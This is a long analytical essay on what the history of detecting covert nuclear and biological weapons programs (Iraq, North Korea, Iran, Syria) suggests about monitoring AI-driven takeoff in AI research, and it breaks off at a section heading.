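# Lessons from detecting covert nuclear and biological weapons programs for AI takeoff monitoring

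## Covert weapons programs and AI takeoff: the background

A covert program is weapons or AI work that a state or company hides from those who would object to it. The known historical cases are weapons programs. Since 1945 several states have hidden nuclear or biological work from treaty partners and rivals, and efforts to detect it have left a long public record of discoveries, misses and mistaken accusations. AI now poses a related problem. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and do a growing part of the research, largely out of public view. If this led to a takeoff, a sharp acceleration of AI progress, outsiders might not notice in time to act. The weapons record is useful because it shows which kinds of evidence reached outsiders and which did not.

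### The two parts of a nuclear program

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than one percent is uranium-235, the lighter isotope that a uranium bomb depends on, and enrichment raises that share. The two isotopes behave alike chemically and differ only slightly in weight, so a single pass through a machine barely separates them, and a plant has to repeat the step many times. To make plutonium, a reactor converts some of the uranium in its fuel, and reprocessing then chemically extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both methods require industrial plants, unusual equipment and a steady flow of nuclear material.

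Plants like these leave signatures, which are traces such as heat, a building, a purchase or a particle that outsiders can notice. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technical questions, surveyed these signatures in its 1993 report *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*. OTA concluded that getting fissile material was the greatest single obstacle for most countries that wanted a bomb, and that producing it gave outsiders their best chance of catching a secret program. It put the cheapest openly built route to one bomb a year at about $200 million. A larger secret program could cost 10 to 50 times as much and still be discovered. But Western agencies had missed a large part of Iraq's program, and OTA expected newer enrichment technology to fit into smaller plants that would be hard to spot from a distance.

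Weaponization is the work of turning fissile material into a usable weapon. It is difficult engineering, but it consists mostly of design, precision manufacture and component testing, and it needs far less floor space and power than an enrichment plant. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses. OTA gave machine tools as an example and noted some overlap with the production of ordinary munitions. A full nuclear test would probably reveal the program, but a state can field a workable weapon without one.

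The law also treats the two parts differently. Most states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as countries without nuclear weapons, and they must open any plant that handles nuclear material for peaceful purposes to international inspection. Finding an uninspected plant is therefore close to finding a violation, though OTA noted an exception for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. Finding a workshop with good machine tools does not prove that a state has broken the treaty.

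### Why a biological program can hide in ordinary institutes

Biological weapons work requires no facility as distinctive as a uranium enrichment plant. Vaccine makers, hospitals and agricultural institutes all grow microbes, store them and study how they cause disease, and a weapons program uses the same skills and largely the same equipment. OTA found no signature that clearly separates research on offensive agents from research on defensive vaccines. The routine work of some nominally civilian facilities gives them the capacity for weapons work. The Soviet Union exploited this overlap on a large scale. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes a Soviet program hidden behind nominally civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises.

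In 1993 the biotechnology industry was young and few developing countries had advanced biomedical facilities. OTA saw this as an advantage for monitoring, because there were few legitimate sites to distinguish from an illegitimate one. That advantage has since shrunk. A contributor to *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes gene editing and synthetic design tools as increasingly available to private firms, small research groups and even amateurs.

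### Who looks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the only relevant body with a large standing inspection system. Its safeguards use accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A state reports what material it has and where, and inspectors check the report. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) traces how the system grew from inspections of declared material to include sampling, seals and cameras.

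Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA finds undeclared sites using voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and its own more limited information, and then investigates the suspect site. The agencies have two broad kinds of source. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and interception, used without the other side's consent. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on them alone to check their early arms treaties. Human sources are people who report from inside, such as defectors, spies, whistleblowers and interviewed employees. OTA thought human sources deserved particular emphasis for biological programs because the physical signs are so ambiguous.

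Academics, independent institutes and journalists also look for covert weapons programs, using commercial satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and official statements. They have less secret information than an intelligence agency, but they can publish their reasoning, which lets others check it.

Biology has no counterpart to the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it was deliberately set up without an inspection body. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes an early conference document on the understanding that verification would rest on national rather than international means. Feakes heads the convention's support unit, a small office that organises meetings and administers the members' voluntary exchange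 of information. According to *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, each member has so far used its own resources to judge whether the others comply. Countries with good intelligence services can do this themselves, but most have to rely on the judgment of others.

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, after a 21-year deadlock, and set up a working group. The group is to report to a review conference in 2027 on seven areas, including compliance and verification, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August delegates had provisionally settled almost all the text, but only on what future verification discussions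 might cover. Five negotiating days remained, all in December 2026, and even if those talks succeed, an inspectorate will still be a long way off.

### Takeoff and its two loops

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI does much of the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) uses the older name, intelligence explosion, for an acceleration in which years of advances happen in months or less. Senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

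AI progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data. Compute means the computing operations used to develop and run AI, or the hardware capacity to perform them. Analysts often measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Algorithmic progress means improvements that let the same compute produce more capable AI. A company that finds a training method twice as efficient gains roughly as much as it would from doubling its chips, without any new construction.

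In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three ways AI could feed back into its own development. It could improve software, improve chip design, and increase the number of chips that factories produce. The first type of explosion involves only software improvements, the second adds improvements in chip design, and the third adds increased chip production.

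In the software loop, AI improves AI through better algorithms and data while hardware stays roughly fixed. An AI system good enough to do research adds to the research workforce. That workforce finds better methods, which produce a system that is more capable or needs less compute to run, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers in the next round. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

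Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that better software means a proportionally larger workforce. If *r* is below 1, each improvement adds too little research effort to sustain the pace, and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If those values held and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

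Those conditions are far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data, and there may well be other obstacles. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It added that new data may not settle the question, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

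In the widest of the three types, the whole-technology loop, AI speeds up the entire chain of software, chip design, chip production, energy and construction. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call this a full-stack intelligence explosion. They expect it to start more gradually because factories take years to build, but think it could eventually become very fast too, even if the software loop had stalled. They also expect its effects to spread over many countries and industries, whereas a software loop would by default concentrate power in one company or country.

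A whole-technology loop is easier to monitor than a software loop because it has to pass through factories, power stations and building sites. A software loop could run in existing data centers, and a company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, before any customer sees it. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains as a gap in the field, and many of the most informative ones, such as the number of experiments that AI agents run, are company secrets.

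### Who would use a warning

Some of the demand for warning comes from inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, later reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", which would be of little use without a way to tell when to use it.

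They differ on how to use the time. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposed that the government set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff towards safety work or towards applying the AI it already has. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to watch foreign AI projects more closely, and health and cybersecurity agencies to strengthen defences whether or not a takeoff comes. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow.

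Rival governments would also want warning, but their responses might be less welcome. A state that believed a competitor was about to gain a decisive lead could try to negotiate, race to catch up, or take or threaten preemptive action, a danger that Chan and colleagues raise. A false alarm, a judgment that a covert program exists when it does not, could therefore be harmful in itself. People would also soon start to ignore a monitoring system that raised false alarms every few months.

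### Three questions, and the comparison to test

"Detecting" a covert program can mean learning that an activity exists, what it is for, or how far along it is. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be useless for another. A satellite picture of an undeclared enrichment plant shows that the plant exists, and treaty law largely settles its purpose, but the picture may reveal little about how much uranium the plant has enriched. A microbiology institute may operate openly and publish papers, in which case the dispute is entirely about its purpose.

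Whether an AI program exists is sometimes in doubt, as when a government suspects a rival of running a secret data center. More often the activity is public, since the leading companies announce that they are trying to automate their own research. Its purpose is harder to determine, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run research experiments in the afternoon. Takeoff is by definition a matter of pace, so to give a warning, monitors need to know how far along the work is and how fast it is moving, which they can't learn just by finding a building full of chips.

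Data centers resemble enrichment plants in that both are large and expensive, draw a great deal of power, and depend on specialised equipment. Algorithm research is more like laboratory work on weapon designs or microbes, because it depends on skilled people and general-purpose tools and its most important product is knowledge. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, makes a similar distinction. He describes data centers and chips as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and he thinks such research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programs. Baker is more hopeful. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. But Baker has in mind training runs on thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors with access to those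 chips, so he is mostly discussing data centers while Scher is mostly discussing algorithm research.

If the comparison is sound, outsiders should be able to detect a whole-technology loop in advance from its construction sites, but they would learn of a software loop late, or mainly from insiders.

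## Case histories of enrichment plants and reactors

If a large AI buildup is easy to see because its sites are big and use a lot of power, enrichment plants and reactors should have been easy to see for the same reason. Six cases allow a rough test of this. In each, a state hid an enrichment plant, a reactor or part of its plutonium production, and enough is now public to say roughly when the work began and how outsiders learned of it.

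These cases involve two enrichment methods. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope concentrates near the wall. Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply.

| Case | Work began | First clue | Kind of source | Became public | What stayed uncertain |
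|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, undeclared enrichment | 1982 | A large plant of unknown purpose at Tarmiya, which a defector helped to explain | Overhead imagery, then a human source | Summer 1991 | Whether the plant would ever have reached full output |
| North Korea, plutonium declaration | 1980s | Samples that did not fit the declaration | Environmental samples taken by inspectors | 1992–93 | How much plutonium North Korea had separated |
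| Iran, Natanz centrifuge plant | 1987 for the program, later for the plant | An exile group's announcement | A non-government group, whose own source remains disputed | August 2002 | The purpose of the plant |
| Iran, Fordow centrifuge plant | 2006 or earlier (Iran said 2007) | Undisclosed | Western intelligence | September 2009 | The start date and the original purpose |
| Syria, reactor near Deir ez-Zor | About 2001 | Signs of nuclear dealings with North Korea, then an unexplained building | Intelligence reports, overhead imagery, photographs from inside | Israeli bombing in September 2007, US explanation in April 2008 | Where the fuel and the reprocessing would have come from |
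| North Korea, centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | 2009, by North Korea's account | A guided tour for the American scientist Siegfried Hecker | An eyewitness whom the state invited | November 2010 | Whether other plants existed |

Some governments knew about these programs before the public dates of discovery, and intelligence agencies rarely disclose what they knew or when. Still, Iraq worked on enrichment for nine years before inspectors uncovered it, and Iran's centrifuge program ran for fifteen years before the public heard of Natanz.

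### Iraq before 1991

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected two research reactors at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), by Jay Davis and David Kay, reports that from 1982 Iraqi engineers built several generations of electromagnetic separators at the same site while these inspections continued. Davis and Kay had both served on the inspection teams that entered Iraq after the Gulf War. The pre-war inspectors' job was to check declared nuclear material, and they did not normally have access even to the building next door. By 1991 the whole program employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and its equipment and staff may have been worth $5–10 billion.

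Intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts did not look for electromagnetic separation because they did not expect anyone to revive a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped as inefficient. Export controls also did not cover the equipment, which any research laboratory could buy. Davis and Kay think politics may have contributed to the oversight, since the United States was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran.

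The production plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, ought to have been easier to recognise. It cost an estimated $2–3 billion, and its substation could supply 175 megawatts. During the war, analysts noticed it and guessed that it made missiles or housed centrifuges. They learned its importance almost by accident, when an American plane, diverted from another mission, fired a few rockets into the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, and large air raids followed. The first UN team to walk through the ruins, in May 1991, ruled out both guesses but was unsure about the largest building.

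During that visit, a defector fled Iraq and claimed to have been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. The defector's testimony made it much easier to see how the heavy power supply, the floor plan and the chemical processing halls fit together, and to connect Tarmiya with an identical site Iraq was building in the north.

Iraq kept hiding the equipment. Overhead surveillance showed crews repeatedly burying large round objects, digging them up and moving them. On 28 June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound at Fallujah, climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. They chased and photographed the convoy, and Iraqi security men shot at them. In early July Iraq declared its enrichment work.

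Eight of a planned 70 separators had been running at Tarmiya. At full capacity the plant could have made 15–30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq said the plant had made about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of only 4 percent. Davis and Kay thought the engineering was excellent but could not say whether all 70 machines would have worked as designed.

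### North Korea's declaration

In North Korea, the first evidence against the government's account came from the inspectors' own measurements. In 1992 the government told the IAEA that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratories found signs of several rounds of reprocessing. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium that has built up, so the amount in a sample gives a rough date for the last separation. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), these results, together with other information from the inspection teams, led the IAEA to conclude that the declared plutonium did not match the work actually done.

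Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that North Korea's plutonium declaration was wrong, but not how much plutonium it had left out. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites that it had learned of from American satellite images. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This success depended on North Korea letting inspectors into the complex and giving them a specific account that a laboratory could check.

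### Natanz and Fordow

An Iranian exile group announced the existence of the Natanz site in August 2002, and Iran confirmed the following February that it was building two centrifuge plants there. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the program back to 1987, when Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. After inspectors reached Natanz, they learned of past enrichment experiments that Iran should have reported and found documents related to weapons production.

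It was less clear whether hiding the plant itself broke the rules. Iran argued that its safeguards terms did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under those terms, a state could legally build for years without declaring the plant, so an undeclared construction site was legally less serious than an undeclared plant in operation.

Fordow lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced it publicly. American officials said they had followed the site for several years, but they have never fully explained what convinced them that its tunnels were meant for centrifuges. Iran said it began the project in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier construction there. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges. Western officials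 argued that this was far too few to fuel a power station and about right for a weapons program. A tunnel entrance alone would not have supported that inference. The United States bombed Fordow in 2025.

### Syria's reactor and the hall at Yongbyon

Syria built a reactor inside a plain square building in the desert near the Euphrates. American officials later explained in unusual detail how they had identified it. They had heard of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea and had found the building on satellite images, but they did not know what it was until they obtained photographs of the inside in 2007, which showed a reactor of the North Korean type. Israel bombed the building that September, and Syria cleared the site and denied that it had held a reactor. IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium there in 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had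 very likely been a reactor.

The best-known signature of plutonium production is the heat from a working reactor, which satellites can detect. Syria's reactor had not yet started up, and it would have given off this heat only after construction was finished.

The centrifuge hall at Yongbyon is the oddest of the six because North Korea revealed it. In November 2010 it took Hecker, a Stanford professor and former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to see a hall that his guides said held 2,000 centrifuges. Outsiders had suspected an enrichment program for years. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, North Korea had acknowledged one to the United States in October 2002. In 2008 Wood and colleagues could cite reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents but no evidence of a plant. *Monitoring nuclear weapons*, an article on the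 website of the detection company Decision Sciences, calls the West's record on covert nuclear work "spotty" and cites the hall as an example.

The hall was also in a complex that satellites had been photographing for decades. North Korea said it had started construction in April 2009, the month it expelled inspectors. If so, it had installed the machines so quickly that Hecker suspected it had already practised somewhere else.

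### What each kind of evidence can show

Overhead imagery can show a site's size and layout, when construction started, how much power the site draws and whether people are suddenly carrying things away. Infrared sensors can also detect a reactor's heat from aircraft or satellites. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that even a small reactor making 8 kilograms of plutonium a year would release about 30 megawatts, enough to be detected this way. Independent analysts now have some of this ability. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes a project in which researchers combined commercial thermal and ordinary images and judged that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably running again.

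But analysts have to know where to look. According to Stanford HAI, commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometres each day, of which one person can review about 100. Roofs also hide most of what analysts need to see. Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA office responsible for Iraq, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that imagery was useful for preparing inspections but "far from sufficient" to establish whether nuclear activity was going on.

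Environmental samples come much closer to proof. Inspectors wipe a surface or collect soil, water or leaves, and a laboratory looks for uranium or plutonium in quantities below a billionth of a gram. No filter stops every particle from escaping. Natural uranium always has nearly the same mix of isotopes, so a particle with a different mix means that someone has enriched uranium somewhere. The mix can also indicate the enrichment method. In Iraq, inspectors took 464 samples of non-nuclear materials in their first eight inspections. Some of the uranium contained far less uranium-235 than the waste of any commercial enrichment plant, and only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, experts took a while to accept that anyone would use electromagnetic separation because it was outdated.

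A particle alone does not show how it reached a site. At Natanz, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad already contaminated. In Iraq, a visiting American scientist apparently shed particles from his home laboratory at several sites, producing false readings. Inspectors can trace such errors, but they need time and repeated access to the sites.

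Material accounting works well against theft or diversion from a declared plant. It gives no information about undeclared plants, which is why Tuwaitha could pass its inspections. The North Korean case showed that material accounting also commits a state to a specific account, which other evidence can contradict if it is false.

Purchase records are better evidence of what a country wants to build than of what it has built. Investigators found that Iraq had imported enough magnet parts for about 10,000 centrifuge motors, and machine tools with fittings made for centrifuge work. The fittings removed most doubt about the purpose, but the quantities were harder to interpret. Iraq handed over only a few unsophisticated centrifuges, so Davis and Kay worried in 1992 that it was still hiding a centrifuge plant, but none turned up. In 2002, the IAEA began reviewing every export contract with Iraq.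 Baute reports that the contracts, even combined with data on secret purchasing attempts, did not show what was happening inside the country.

In three or four of the six cases, a person supplied key missing information. The defector helped explain Tarmiya. The exile group named Natanz, and independent analysts then found it on commercial satellite images. Hecker's visit revealed what one of the buildings at Yongbyon contained. Syria is the fourth case if photographs from inside a building count as a human source, though how they were obtained remains secret. North Korea's plutonium declaration does not fit the pattern, and the public record on Fordow is too thin to tell. The sample is small and cannot include programs that were successfully concealed.

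R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), similarly says in MIT News' *Explained* that traditional intelligence, rather than IAEA inspections, provided the most powerful insights into Iran's program. He adds that such intelligence can be unreliable, especially in closed societies like North Korea. Baute is more wary, because anyone can embellish or invent a story that nobody can check. He asks how many of the alarming defector reports about Iraq after 1998 could have been settled quickly if inspectors had been in the country. A human source can direct analysts to a building, but someone usually has to visit it before they can rely much on the claim.

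### From diffusion plants to centrifuge halls

The first enrichment plants were conspicuous. In 1943 the United States began building K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. According to the K-25 History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee*, the four-storey building was nearly a mile from end to end, covered 44 acres and was the largest in the world under one roof. The belief that enrichment is conspicuous is still common. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes enrichment and reprocessing as producing detectable emissions or needing large, observable infrastructure.

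Diffusion needed so much space because each barrier separates the isotopes only slightly. Engineers measure this with the separation factor, which compares the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the two streams leaving a stage. A factor of 1 means no separation. According to Wood and colleagues, the factor is at most 1.004 for diffusion and typically 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. Because the gains multiply from one stage to the next, a centrifuge plant needs far fewer stages, and it doesn't need the hundreds or thousands of large compressors that pushed gas through the diffusion barriers.

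The power demand fell accordingly, from about 10,000 watts per square metre for a diffusion plant to 160 for a typical centrifuge plant, according to Wood and colleagues. The lower figure is comparable to that of a food service building. Infrared imaging cannot pick out a centrifuge plant, which can look like any other industrial building from outside. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so air tends to leak in rather than gas out, and the traces that do escape are undetectable beyond a few kilometres. Environmental sampling can therefore confirm a suspicion about a centrifuge plant, but it is a poor way to search for one.

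American officials anticipated secret centrifuge plants by 1960. The National Security Archive (2012) published a declassified study from that year in which Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult to build". The study estimated that the plant would need about 4 megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant, and would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. Union Carbide expected the work to take even an advanced country about five years, and in 1964 it raised the estimate to eight years for a country without knowledge of American work. Meanwhile, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people got a set of linked centrifuges running within 15 months.

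Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (*International Security*), argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's description of how far the requirements fell. The early American effort used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. By 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

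Kemp's argument is persuasive about the plant but less so about the program around it. Iraq's centrifuge work floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped, and Iran bought from Khan's network. Relying on foreign suppliers added people who could talk and shipments that left records. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp allows that some states, including Libya and possibly Iraq, lack the institutions to run a research program. He also says that making fissile material is still "a major operation that requires people and time", which gives traditional intelligence some chance of finding it.

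Technical detection has not solved the problem of finding undeclared sites. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment hoped that methods then under development would significantly improve the chances of locating them, though it warned that monitoring the air over wide areas would be very expensive. Two decades later Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system. He blamed high costs, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how strong the signals would be. Kemp thought further research could help but expected long-term verification to depend on other methods. He has since proposed cheap sensors for a kind of dust unique to uranium processing. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016), in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, add that an inspector who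 declares a country free of secret plants is trying to prove a negative.

Enrichment is therefore conspicuous when it is done in diffusion plants, but not in small centrifuge plants. Even a huge plant that uses a lot of power can be misinterpreted, as Tarmiya was. Analysts could see the plant but did not expect Iraq to use such an old enrichment method. States can also choose a method to avoid detection. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the supplies would have attracted attention.

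Enrichment plants have shrunk, and algorithmic progress similarly reduces the hardware needed for a given AI capability. A monitor who watches only for data centers above a fixed size will therefore miss more over time. The comparison is limited because a company seeking the most capable system has reason to use the hardware it saves to build a larger one.

### How the Iraqi failure led to the Additional Protocol

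Before 1991 the IAEA inspected what each state had declared and did not check whether the declaration was complete. It assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants. But the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so they would probably have turned away any information a service offered. The IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so, and Davis and Kay found no record of any treaty member requesting one in Iraq.

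The ceasefire terms after the Gulf War gave inspectors in Iraq far wider rights, including in principle the right to go anywhere. They learned how much they could achieve with unannounced visits, samples and tips from governments. In 1993 the IAEA launched a reform effort, Programme 93+2, to bring some of these rights and methods into ordinary safeguards. Its board endorsed the general direction in March 1995 and in 1997 approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards.

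A state under the protocol must declare much more, including nuclear fuel research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit and take environmental samples at places outside the old list, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They do not have to accuse the state of anything first. Baker stresses this because such visits face a much lower political bar than a special inspection.

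Baute believes that with these powers inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That seems right, because they were already on the site and needed only to get into more of its buildings. It is less clear that the powers would have been enough at Tarmiya, which was not on any list. Inspectors would have needed a reason to suspect Tarmiya before going there, most likely from a government or a defector.

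The protocol also binds only states that accept it. Iran signed in 2003 but did not ratify, and it applied the terms voluntarily until early 2006. Much of the construction at Fordow came after that. Iran applied the terms again under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and inspectors made at least 60 visits to places outside its declared program in roughly the next three years, according to MIT News. North Korea has never signed a protocol, and Syria had none in force when Israel bombed its reactor.

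Allison and Herzog see the protocol as an example of detection improving in jumps, each after a crisis. Its new rules came six years after the discoveries in Iraq, and countries then had to sign up one at a time.

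## Case histories of nuclear weaponization work

Weaponization leaves much less for outsiders to find than enrichment plants and reactors do, and it is the part of nuclear weapons work most like algorithm research in AI. Iran and South Africa differ in how much they have admitted. Iran denies that it ever sought a weapon, and investigators have spent more than twenty years reconstructing what it did. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and then disclosed the program publicly.

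### Why the work leaves few signatures

A weapon design team needs offices, computers, workshops and a place to test conventional explosives. South Africa had at most a few hundred people building its weapons, a small fraction of the workforce in Iraq's nuclear program. Their main building was on the grounds of a vehicle-testing site near Pretoria, where another industrial building would not stand out. Armies and mining companies also test explosives, and many kinds of laboratories buy the instruments that record such tests, so a single purchase or explosion is weak evidence of a weapons program.

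Designers can also do much of their work before they have any enriched uranium or plutonium. Environmental sampling, which exposed North Korea's false declaration, may then have nothing to detect. Safeguards agreements, as Mayhew and colleagues describe them, apply to nuclear material, so a state can also argue that the IAEA has no right to inspect a workshop that has never held any.

### The AMAD Plan

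The AMAD Plan was a crash program to build nuclear weapons that Iran ran until 2003 under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes four sites that the IAEA has investigated since 2019 and mentions roughly 15 other major ones. David Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has long tracked Iran's nuclear sites and favours a hard line on them. The paper also traces the Fordow enrichment plant to the AMAD Plan. If this is right, Iranian documents have shown what Fordow was for, which could not be determined from pictures of its tunnels.

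Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the program, was one of the first sites to attract inspectors. Iran cleared it in late 2003 and early 2004. Albright's institute published satellite images of the clearance, and the IAEA used them to request a visit, which Iran allowed in June 2004. By then the clearance had destroyed evidence that could have explained the site. Too little was left for inspectors to take useful samples, and Iran refused to show them the rubble it had carted away.

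After that, most of what outsiders learned came from paper. The main judgments came in this order:

| Date | Who judged, and what | Main evidence | Time since the 2003 halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | US agencies: Iran had stopped weapons work in autumn 2003 | Notes of Iranian officers, by press accounts | 4 years |
| November 2011 | IAEA: Iran had run a structured program before the end of 2003 | Documents, purchase records, interviews | 8 years |
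| December 2015 | IAEA: the effort was coordinated until 2003, and some work went on until 2009 | The earlier file, Iran's answers, a few samples | 12 years |
| April 2018 | Israel: Iran had planned an arsenal and kept the files | Iran's own archive | 14 years |
| May 2025 | IAEA: Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in the program | Samples, documents, satellite images | 21 years |

### From the 2007 estimate to the closed file

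In December 2007 the US intelligence agencies published the main points of a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment. They had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 they had judged that Iran was determined to build a weapon. Newspapers attributed the change to newly obtained notes in which Iranian officers complained about the order to stop. The agencies, wary after their errors on Iraq in 2002, also considered whether Iran had planted the notes.

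In the estimate, the agencies defined a weapons program narrowly, as design work, weaponization and secret enrichment, which left out the enrichment Iran was doing openly. They also thought that Iran was, at a minimum, keeping open the option of building a weapon. Many readers nonetheless took the estimate to mean that Iran no longer wanted a bomb. Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, accepted that Iran had stopped its weapons program for a time but believed it had restarted it.

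The IAEA published its own case on Iran in an annex to its November 2011 report. A member state had given the agency over a thousand pages of documents, and more than ten countries had supplied further information, including purchase records, financial records and details of travel by people said to be involved. Inspectors had also interviewed members of the supply network that had sold Iran its centrifuge technology. Iran called the documents forgeries. The IAEA judged the information credible overall because separate sources agreed with one another. That test is sensible but limited, since much of the material came from governments that already suspected Iran. The agency concluded that Iran had run a structured program before the end of 2003 and that some of the work might still be going on.

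The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers required the IAEA to finish this inquiry. Iran answered some of the agency's questions, and inspectors entered a building at the Parchin military site that they had been asking to see for more than three years. Satellite images had shown Iran altering the site during that time. Samples contained two particles that might have been processed uranium, too few to prove anything. In December the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out coordinated weapons-related work before the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The agency's board closed the inquiry that month.

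### The archive and the report of May 2025

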